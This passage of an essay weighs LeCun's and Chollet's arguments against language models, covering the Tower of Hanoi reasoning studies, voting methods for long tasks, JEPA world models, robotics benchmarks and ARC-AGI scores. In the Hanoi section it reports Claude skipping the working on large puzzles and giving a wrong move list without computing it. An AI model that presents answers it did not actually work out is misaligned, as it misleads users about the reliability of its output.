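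Lack of practice only partly explained the failures. Dziri and her coauthors fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the problem sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step. Training it far beyond the point where its scores stopped improving didn't help either, though one of the two runs cost $50,000.

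Dziri and colleagues also compared each step of the models' working with the correct calculation. Wrong numbers came more often from a correct operation on an earlier wrong number than from a fresh mistake, which is the accumulation that LeCun describes. But a mistake in the working didn't always lead to a wrong answer. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorized products.

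The same paper contains a more careful version of LeCun's formula, for a calculation that applies one operation over and over. Let *ε* be the chance of an error at each step, and let *c* be the greatest chance that a wrong value becomes right again at the next step. If *s*ₙ is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *ε* − *c*) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

As the calculation gets longer, this upper limit approaches *c* ÷ (*c* + *ε*). If recovery is impossible, *c* is 0 and the chance of success falls to zero, as LeCun says. But with *ε* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.09, the limit levels off at 90%.

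Dziri and colleagues still expected failure because they assumed that *c* is much smaller than *ε*. They were thinking of recovery by luck, where an operation on a wrong number happens to give the right result. This assumption is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its work, but a model that does can recover by catching its errors, and the theorem doesn't specify how often that happens. Miranda proposes to estimate this by fitting both formulas to the success rates of models that work with a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, but gives no results yet.

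### Apple's puzzles

The models that Dziri and her coauthors tested had no reasoning training. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, some of whom had also worked on the kiwi problem, tested whether reasoning models did better. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for intermediate moves. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

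The reasoning models beat ordinary language models on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. It often solved seven disks but almost never eight. Near the size where they began to fail almost every time, the reasoning models also wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

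These results don't fit LeCun's formula well, though people often cite them in support of him. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves and the seven-disk solution takes 127, so with a constant chance of error per move, the success rate at eight disks should be about the square of the rate at seven. A model that solves 80% of the seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64% of the eight-disk ones, but Claude solved hardly any. A constant error rate also means the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves whatever the puzzle's size. Claude's first mistake came at around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. In a puzzle about getting actors and their agents across a river, it came after about four moves. So the chance of error per move depended on the puzzle and its size.

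Unlucky token choices don't explain the collapse either. Shojaee and colleagues set the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus linked the results to the argument he has made since 1998 that neural networks break down outside their training data. He wrote that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and that if models such as Claude and o3 could not, their chances of reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

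### The rebuttals

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He calculated that each move takes about ten tokens to write down, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't fit the full solution for more than 12 or 13 disks. Apple had nevertheless counted failures on larger puzzles. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so no model could have passed those cases. When he instead asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

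Marcus later reported in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the reply had started as a joke and contained mathematical errors. Lawsen, who says Claude Opus did most of the writing, corrected one mistake about token counts. But his two main complaints had some merit, because Apple's revised paper leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs.

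Output limits don't explain every failure. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called that explanation a partial truth and noted that the models already failed at eight disks. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate. The models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution.

The LessWrong post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a rerun of the Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting at nine disks, the model wrote that listing all the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. This would explain why the models' written reasoning got shorter, and it means that many of the failures on large puzzles came from models refusing to work through the moves. It doesn't explain the failures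 at eight disks.

The same post also reported that Claude did much better on the three-pair river puzzle under its usual name, "missionaries and cannibals", than with actors and agents, and sometimes gave the right answer even though its working had not reached it. That looks like recall of a published solution, much like the effect of disguised names on planning puzzles. The result helps the skeptics, but it supports Marcus's argument about familiarity rather than LeCun's about length.

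Marcus and his critics disagree most about whether writing a program should count. Apple's researchers excluded tools to test the models' own reasoning. Marcus regards success with code as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, since code consists of explicit symbols and rules, and he may be right. But the post argues that a person asked for 1,023 moves without error would write a program too, and that commercial chatbots can already run one. Marcus accepts that many people fail at eight disks but, as with the reversal curse, he wants AGI to do better than people, combining their adaptability with a computer's reliability. For AGI in the ordinary sense, it is enough that a system can recognize when a task calls for a program and write it.

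### Small improvements and long tasks

LeCun's formula can also support optimism. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a single-step test will barely show the change, but the task length at which a model has even odds of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

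Sinha and colleagues gave models all the knowledge and the plan a long task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text before them. Errors were therefore not independent, and as LeCun would expect, one error made the next more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this, which fits the skeptics' claim that a bigger model alone wouldn't fix it. But letting the models think before each answer, a technique already in use, reduced the effect and let them carry out much longer tasks in one go.

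In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used a small, cheap OpenAI model that would be unlikely to solve the puzzle in a single answer. The system asked for each move in a separate question, which gave the model the current position and the strategy. It asked each question several times, discarded badly formed replies, and accepted a move once it was a fixed number of votes ahead of any other.

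A short calculation shows why voting works so well. Suppose each reply is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that all the wrong replies to a question agree, which is the worst case. If a move needs a lead of *k* votes, the wrong one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 99^*k*)

With a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 970,000, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 34%. With a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99%. Without voting, a perfect run would be practically impossible. Independence between errors helps here, because a mistake the model made every time would outvote the right answer.

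The demonstration refutes the claim that a system built on a language model must fail on very long tasks. But people had divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy, and each step required looking only at the current position. Most long projects don't divide so easily. A programmer or a manager has to work out what the steps are, and may discover halfway through that the plan was wrong.

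Tests of AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, come closer to ordinary work. The research organization METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it estimated that length at about an hour for the best model, mostly on software tasks, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent writes so many tokens in such a task that, if every error were fatal, it would almost never succeed even at an error rate of 0.1% per token.

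The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's results fit a simple rule fairly well, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Agents do fail more often on longer tasks, roughly as LeCun predicted. But the failure rate per minute has fallen as agents have improved. Under this rule, it halves every time the length of task they can complete doubles.

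Mistakes are also unusually easy to correct in software. An agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so it doesn't have to notice every mistake on its own. An agent advising on a company's strategy may get no such signal for months. Success at long programming tasks is therefore weaker evidence that agents can do work in which mistakes stay hidden.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, and it describes well what happens when a model must write a long answer in one pass with no way to check it. His conclusion that the problem can't be fixed also assumes that *e* will stop falling and that models can't repair most of their errors, and the evidence since 2024 is against both assumptions. Systems that use reasoning, tools and voting still rely on models that write one token after another, and LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would be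 "extremely different" from such models. If he counted these methods as the major redesign he asked for, then the redesign came too quickly to support a long timeline. A skeptic could still use the argument for jobs that are long, hard to divide and slow to reveal mistakes, but would have to show that error rates on those jobs are not falling as they have in software.

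## LeCun's argument that text cannot teach the physical world

LeCun thinks that text leaves out too much about the physical world, so a model trained only on text would lack that knowledge even if it never made mistakes. In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he gave the example of an object on a table, which obviously moves if you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" was "never going to learn about this".

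That claim is about which facts appear in text. LeCun also argues more broadly that text contains too little information about the world, and that predicting words or pixels is the wrong way to learn about it. The three claims have fared very differently.

### The object on the table

ChatGPT came out ten months later, running on GPT-3.5. When users asked it LeCun's question, it answered that the object would move with the table. GPT-4 gave the same answer in 2023, and newer models do too. These trials were informal and the answer is easy to guess, so they are weak evidence that the models understood friction. But LeCun had said that no language model would ever learn this fact, and that prediction failed within a year.

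Contamination probably doesn't explain the early successes, because GPT-3.5's training data and most of GPT-4's ended in September 2021, before the podcast. Newer models may well have trained on the transcript, which is on the web and includes LeCun's statement of the fact.

The fact was in text already, though. Physics textbooks ask when a crate will slide on the bed of an accelerating truck, which is the same problem. The object stays in place on the table as long as

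acceleration of the table ≤ μ × *g*

where μ measures the friction between the two surfaces and *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. If μ is 0.3, the limit is about 2.9. Someone who takes half a second to get a table moving at half a meter per second accelerates it at only 1, so a phone on top goes along. A hard enough jerk would leave the phone behind.

A model may not even need the textbook. People write about glasses that rattle when someone bumps the table and plates that slide off a tilted tray, and a model can infer a lot from what these writers take for granted. The Othello model similarly worked out the board from lists of moves. On the podcast, LeCun compared learning from text to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense facts by hand, and called the approach basically hopeless. But Cyc's staff had to think of each fact and write it down, while a language model can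 also learn facts that no writer meant to state.

### What a child sees

LeCun defended his second claim, which doesn't depend on any one example, by comparing how much data language models and children take in. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he told Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, that a large language model trains on roughly 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old, he said, has taken in about the same amount of data, 10^14 bytes, through the eyes alone.

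The total is plausible, since four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, which at 2 megabytes per second makes 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. (The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes per second, which would make the total ten times larger.) The comparison is harder to interpret, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a count of bytes exaggerates how much new information arrives. A defender of LeCun can answer that this repetition is useful, because a learner discovers how things behave by predicting one moment from another.

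Children born blind learn that objects on a table move with it, although they get none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. This counts against his emphasis on the volume of visual data, but not against his view that a learner needs contact with the world, because they learn by touching and moving things rather than from text. His own account of infants also suggests that physical interaction can make up for having less visual data. He told Manyika that babies work out at around eight months that unsupported objects fall, and that they check this by throwing toys off their highchairs. By then they have seen only a fraction of a four-year-old's 10^14 bytes.

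Brown replied that simple rules can produce great complexity when scaled up, as they do in evolution. He pointed out that language models solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was leveling off. This is a good answer to the claim that text prediction yields only shallow abilities. It is weaker against LeCun's argument, because mathematicians write down nearly everything another mathematician needs, while few people have described how firmly to grip a wet plate.

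### World models and JEPA

In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun names three limitations of language models. The first, described earlier, is that developers can't train a model on every possible question. The other two are that a system shouldn't try to predict every detail of a partly unpredictable world, and that language models have no world model to plan with. He does not include missing facts among the three.

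A world model, in LeCun's sense, works like this:

state + action → next state

The state might be the positions of a table and a phone, and the action a push of ten centimeters to the left. The model should predict that both end up ten centimeters further left. A robot with such a model can plan by trying many actions in the model and carrying out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. It can do this in a new situation without having been trained on the right answer. LeCun says that a pure language model does no such search. He grants that some systems now generate many answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models.

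Newer models can build something like a world model when they need one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model explored unfamiliar puzzle environments and wrote down their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Such rules specify what each action will do. Unlike a kitchen, though, a puzzle on a grid has few moving parts and no friction, and it can be described exactly in symbols.

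LeCun's objection to predicting every detail is easiest to see with video. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. A network that must output a single next frame, and is penalized for the squared error of every pixel, does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, an impossible frame with a half-transparent ball on each side. The network could instead assign a probability to every possible frame, but there are more than 10^473,000 possible color images of even 256 by 256 pixels.

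This argument is weaker than it looks, because there are also far too many possible pages of text to list. Language models avoid this problem by assigning probabilities one token at a time. Image generators that use diffusion learn to make a noisy picture slightly less noisy, and repeating this step produces a sharp picture without a list of probabilities. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that combines diffusion with prediction of what comes next. The model generates up to a minute of video that stays consistent in three dimensions, and it improves with more computation. LeCun responds to such efforts that cutting video into tokens "doesn't work that well". Generating a consistent room is also different from predicting what will happen when a robot pushes something in it.

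His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. Let *o* be what the camera shows now, *a* the robot's action, and *o*′ what the camera shows next. One network, the encoder *E*, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A second, the predictor *P*, takes the current list and the action and predicts the next list. In the version that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses for robots, training lowers, in slightly simplified form,

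‖*P*(*E*(*o*), *a*) − *E*(*o*′)‖² + λ*R*

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. Because the encoder is trained too, it can learn to leave out details that nobody could predict, such as reflections flickering on the phone's screen. It could also learn to produce the same list for every picture, which would make prediction perfect and the model useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. *R* is a penalty that prevents it by keeping the lists varied, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted list is closest to the goal's list.

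LeCun compares this to astronomy. Seen from Earth, some planets appear to move backward at times, and this motion is hard to predict until you describe all the planets as circling the Sun. The idea also has some experimental support. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey of world models, cites a study finding that JEPA's usefulness for planning depends on predicting summaries rather than pixels and on taking the action into account.

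### What AMI Labs has shown

The most concrete results for JEPA come from research groups LeCun has worked with, not from his company. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints the summary of V-JEPA 2, which his former colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its data, picking up objects and putting them down to match a picture of the goal. The training used very little robot data, but picking up objects and putting them down is about the simplest thing a robot arm does.

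Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun coauthored, made the training much simpler. Their model has 15 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, remains competitive with them on a range of control tasks, and reliably detects physically implausible events. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports more mixed results from papers that followed in May, which supported JEPA's aim but found current models brittle. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero said in October that they had shown that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

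AMI Labs' website lists aims, from industrial process control to healthcare, but no results. Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president of world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The case for JEPA therefore still rests on small demonstrations, though the lack of results from such a new company isn't evidence that JEPA will fail.

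### Language models in robot bodies

GPT-3.5 trained on text alone, but the strongest models of 2026 also train on images. Their successes therefore can't show that text is enough, and LeCun can fairly say that developers added images because it wasn't. His third claim covers these models too, because he objects to "tokenizing the world" and training on it in the usual way. If he is right about the training objective, a language model trained on images should still be bad at physical tasks.

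Google tried a direct version of this in 2023. Its researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output positions for a robot's gripper instead of words (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Such a model is called a vision-language-action model. The largest version was the most capable, but it produced only one to three commands a second.

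Google DeepMind released a model of this type in November 2026, announced in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that humanoid robots used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and place them in containers in the order the line needed. A second model kept track of the overall job. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of trials. One failure in 25 would be too many for most assembly lines, as a commenter quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) pointed out. In laboratory tests, the model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox lid and 52% of the time at sweeping trash into a dustpan, up from 0% on both tasks with the previous model.

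These models had special training on robots, so their results don't show how much a general model can do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put general models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor.

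In the debate with Brown, LeCun had said that no robot could yet clear the table or fill the dishwasher. Filling the dishwasher was one of the simulated humanoid's tasks, and in 90 attempts the models got five dishes into the rack. None got any laundry into the washing machine.

Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the body. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which general models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but lost at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one case a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After being told to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted it properly with both hands. The model could evidently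 carry out the right grip and lacked only the sense to choose it. This is the sort of physical common sense LeCun has in mind, yet one sentence of text was enough to supply it.

Williams also reports that GPT-6 Astra is too slow for most robot work, because it has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, and far too large to run on board a robot. A small model like LeCun's has a clear advantage in both respects. Roboticists might combine the two, with a large model selecting actions and a small one moving the arm.

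These failures would support a long timeline if general models had stopped improving on them, but in late 2026 the models were improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but general language models hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. LeCun may still be right that JEPA is a better way to learn about the physical world, but for a timeline it matters whether models trained to predict tokens can learn enough about it anyway. So far they have got further with robots than anything AMI Labs has shown.

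## Chollet's argument and the ARC-AGI puzzles

LeCun's best examples require a robot, or at least some knowledge of how objects behave. Chollet made a similar argument using puzzles of colored squares on a small grid, which require neither. Until late 2024 he argued that language models would keep scoring near zero on such puzzles however large they became, and for about four years they did.

### Stored patterns and new tasks

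Chollet explained his reasoning in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation he and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A program here is any procedure that turns an input into an output, such as putting a sentence into the past tense. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the stored program that fits it best and applies it. Chollet calls this "memorize, fetch, apply".

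With enough training data, such a system can become very good at any particular task. But a task that fits none of the stored programs requires a new program built from parts of the old ones, and Chollet thought language models could not build one while answering a question. A larger model stores more programs, but that doesn't help with a puzzle whose rule no model has stored. Chollet therefore expected scores on such puzzles to stay low as models grew. This prediction is easier to test than Marcus's lists, because Chollet settled on the kind of task in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

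In ARC-AGI-1, the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, and the rules assume only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scoring private.

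Willison (2024) describes one puzzle in which the solver must draw a line between single blue squares, and any rectangle the line crosses must turn blue. Here is a small puzzle with the same rule, where 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

```
Example input      Example output

0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 2 2 0 0 0      0 0 1 1 0 0 0
1 0 2 2 0 0 1      1 1 1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0 0
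0 2 2 0 0 0 0      0 2 2 0 0 0 0

New input          Answer

0 0 0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 2 2 2 0 0 0      0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 2 2      0 0 0 1 0 2 2
0 0 0 0 0 2 2      0 0 0 1 0 2 2
0 0 0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 0 0 0
```

In the example, a blue square sits at each end of the third row. In the output, a blue line joins them. The upper red rectangle, which the line crosses, has turned entirely blue, including the part above the row. The lower rectangle, which the line misses, is still red. The rule must be to join the blue squares and recolor whatever the line hits. In the new grid, the blue squares are at the top and bottom of a column, so the line runs downward, turns the wide rectangle blue and leaves the square one red. A solver that had only stored "fill the row" would get this wrong. People take about 30 seconds on average over a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1.

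### From zero to 87.5%

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Simpler software did better. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, and Chollet puts the best results from this kind of brute-force search at up to 50%. The comparison reflects badly on the language models, but it also counts against the test, since a method that few people would call intelligent could solve up to half of it.

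Neural networks caught up in the 2024 competition because of test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's parameters on a puzzle's examples before the network answers. This technique raised the score on the private puzzles to 53.5%. The result fits Chollet's argument reasonably well, because such a network changes for each new task.

Then, on December 20, 2024, ARC Prize published results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

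| Attempts per puzzle | Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. By its totals, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the extra 12 points came from more attempts rather than longer ones.

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". He guessed that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning and uses another model to pick out the promising ones. If so, the written reasoning would be the new program that older models could not build.

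OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested one without that training, so nobody could tell how much of the score depended on it. In April 2025, ARC Prize said that the o3 OpenAI released to customers was a different version. It later wrote, in its analysis of the released model, that the preview had applied "near-max resources" to the test. The result therefore showed that a language model could solve these puzzles, but not that anyone could yet buy one that solved them at a reasonable price.

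### What Chollet revised and what he kept

Chollet gave up the claim that no language model can work out a solution to a new task while answering. He still argued that making a model bigger is not enough, and that nobody could have got o3's results by applying more computation to GPT-4. Whether o3 was itself a kind of scaling is disputed. In the summary of a later talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) maintained that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The evidence supports him on this. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the newest language models still did poorly on the first set of puzzles when they had to answer without reasoning.

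He also saw two weaknesses in o3. Its programs were written in ordinary language, so it could not run them to check whether they worked, and he thought it relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had written and labeled. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that overcomes the first weakness, in which the language model writes its solutions as real programs, runs them on the examples and revises them. Chollet had long recommended a similar design, in which a neural network suggests programs and a computer checks them.

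His later comments were more guarded. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models in importance but said that AGI still needed new ideas. In March 2026, in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet said that models have "very low ability to recombine" what they know when they face something new. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that o3 had fixed the problem, unless he meant that the ability had gone from nothing to a little. *ARC-AGI-3*, which he coauthored, says that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence".

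The same report argues that these models reason well only where they know the field and their answers could be checked exactly during training, while human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". The claim about models is well supported, since they have improved fastest in programming and mathematics. The contrast with people seems exaggerated. Someone who has never studied chemistry can't plan the synthesis of a drug either, however well they reason about other things.

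### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A puzzle may apply several rules in sequence or use a shape as a symbol, so that the number of holes in the shape might determine the color of something else. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to ensure that people could solve every one, though the average time rose from 30 seconds to 300. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% even with a great deal of computation, and that a smart person would score over 95%. At launch, reasoning models scored in the single digits.

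*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles, at under $8 a puzzle, by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well beyond human level. That can only mean the level of an average person, because human testers had collectively solved the whole set.

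Public puzzles can end up in training data, so the private score is better evidence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 91.25% in the December 2026 results. Yi-Chia Chen built the winning system, and four teams passed the 85% mark, which no one had reached in the two previous years. The competition bars internet access, so entrants could not use the strongest commercial models. Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, ran an open language model on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours.

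### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the fixed puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. Each new level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all.

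Scoring depends on the number of moves. For each level a model completes, it gets

(human moves ÷ model's moves)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. "Human moves" is the count for roughly the middle performer among the people who finished that level. If that person took 10 moves and the model takes 20, it gets 25%, and if it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores

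(1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%

A model can therefore score low despite partial success. For example, a model that finishes every level but always takes 26% more moves than the human baseline scores only about 63%.

The table shows how official scores rose during 2026. In the standard setup, only the model's own notes carry over from one move to the next. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

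| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the spring, ARC Prize analyzed 160 runs by two models that had scored below 1% and traced their failures to three recurring mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026). About four months later, a successor had nearly finished the test. Chollet had expected this to take about a year. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex quotes him as saying that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated".

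Chollet had designed the games to measure an ability he thought AI still lacked, which was exploring an unfamiliar situation and learning from it efficiently. GPT-6 Astra no longer shows that weakness on these games. ARC Prize found that it used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels. More reasoning also made it cheaper to run. In the standard setup, it scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, because it reasoned more before each move and needed fewer moves.

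People are still cheaper than Astra. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game. Astra therefore cost about 17 times as much as a person, while o3's most expensive setting had cost about 900 times as much.

Chollet's other reservation, which he gave to Fast Company Middle East before any model had done well, is that the games contain the right ingredients of intelligence but in very small amounts. A player needs five or ten minutes of learning and a simple picture of causes and effects, whereas a person goes on learning for decades. He said even a near-perfect score would not be human level. He is right that learning a game in ten minutes is weak evidence of an ability to keep learning for years. But he now needs evidence from longer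 tasks to support his view, because his own test no longer supplies any.

### Grids as text

A person sees a puzzle as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as rows of numbers. In the small puzzle above, a person can see at a glance that the two blue squares in the new grid line up, but in the text they are 28 numbers apart, and nothing marks them as being in the same column. In a 30-by-30 grid, even two cells that touch vertically are 30 numbers apart. Critics of the test could reasonably say that GPT-4o's 5% score partly reflected difficulty perceiving the grids.

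The jump to 75.7% limits how much this can explain, because o3 got its grids as text too. The handicap may have been real, but a model could overcome it by reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a direct test on the games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University wrote to help it manage its history. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. The report concludes that neither how models perceive the grids nor the format of their replies was limiting their performance.

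That was right about perception, at least in the first game, but another part of the setup was holding models back. In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game. In official testing, no leading model had got past the first level of that game. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move and had to rely on a notepad would also do badly.

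The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter score seems a fairer measure of what a model can do, because preserving reasoning adds no hints about the games. Preserving reasoning also can't account for the whole improvement. Intenex quotes an estimate from the published results that Sol would have scored about 30% with its reasoning preserved, far below Astra's 99.9%.

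### Practice on similar puzzles

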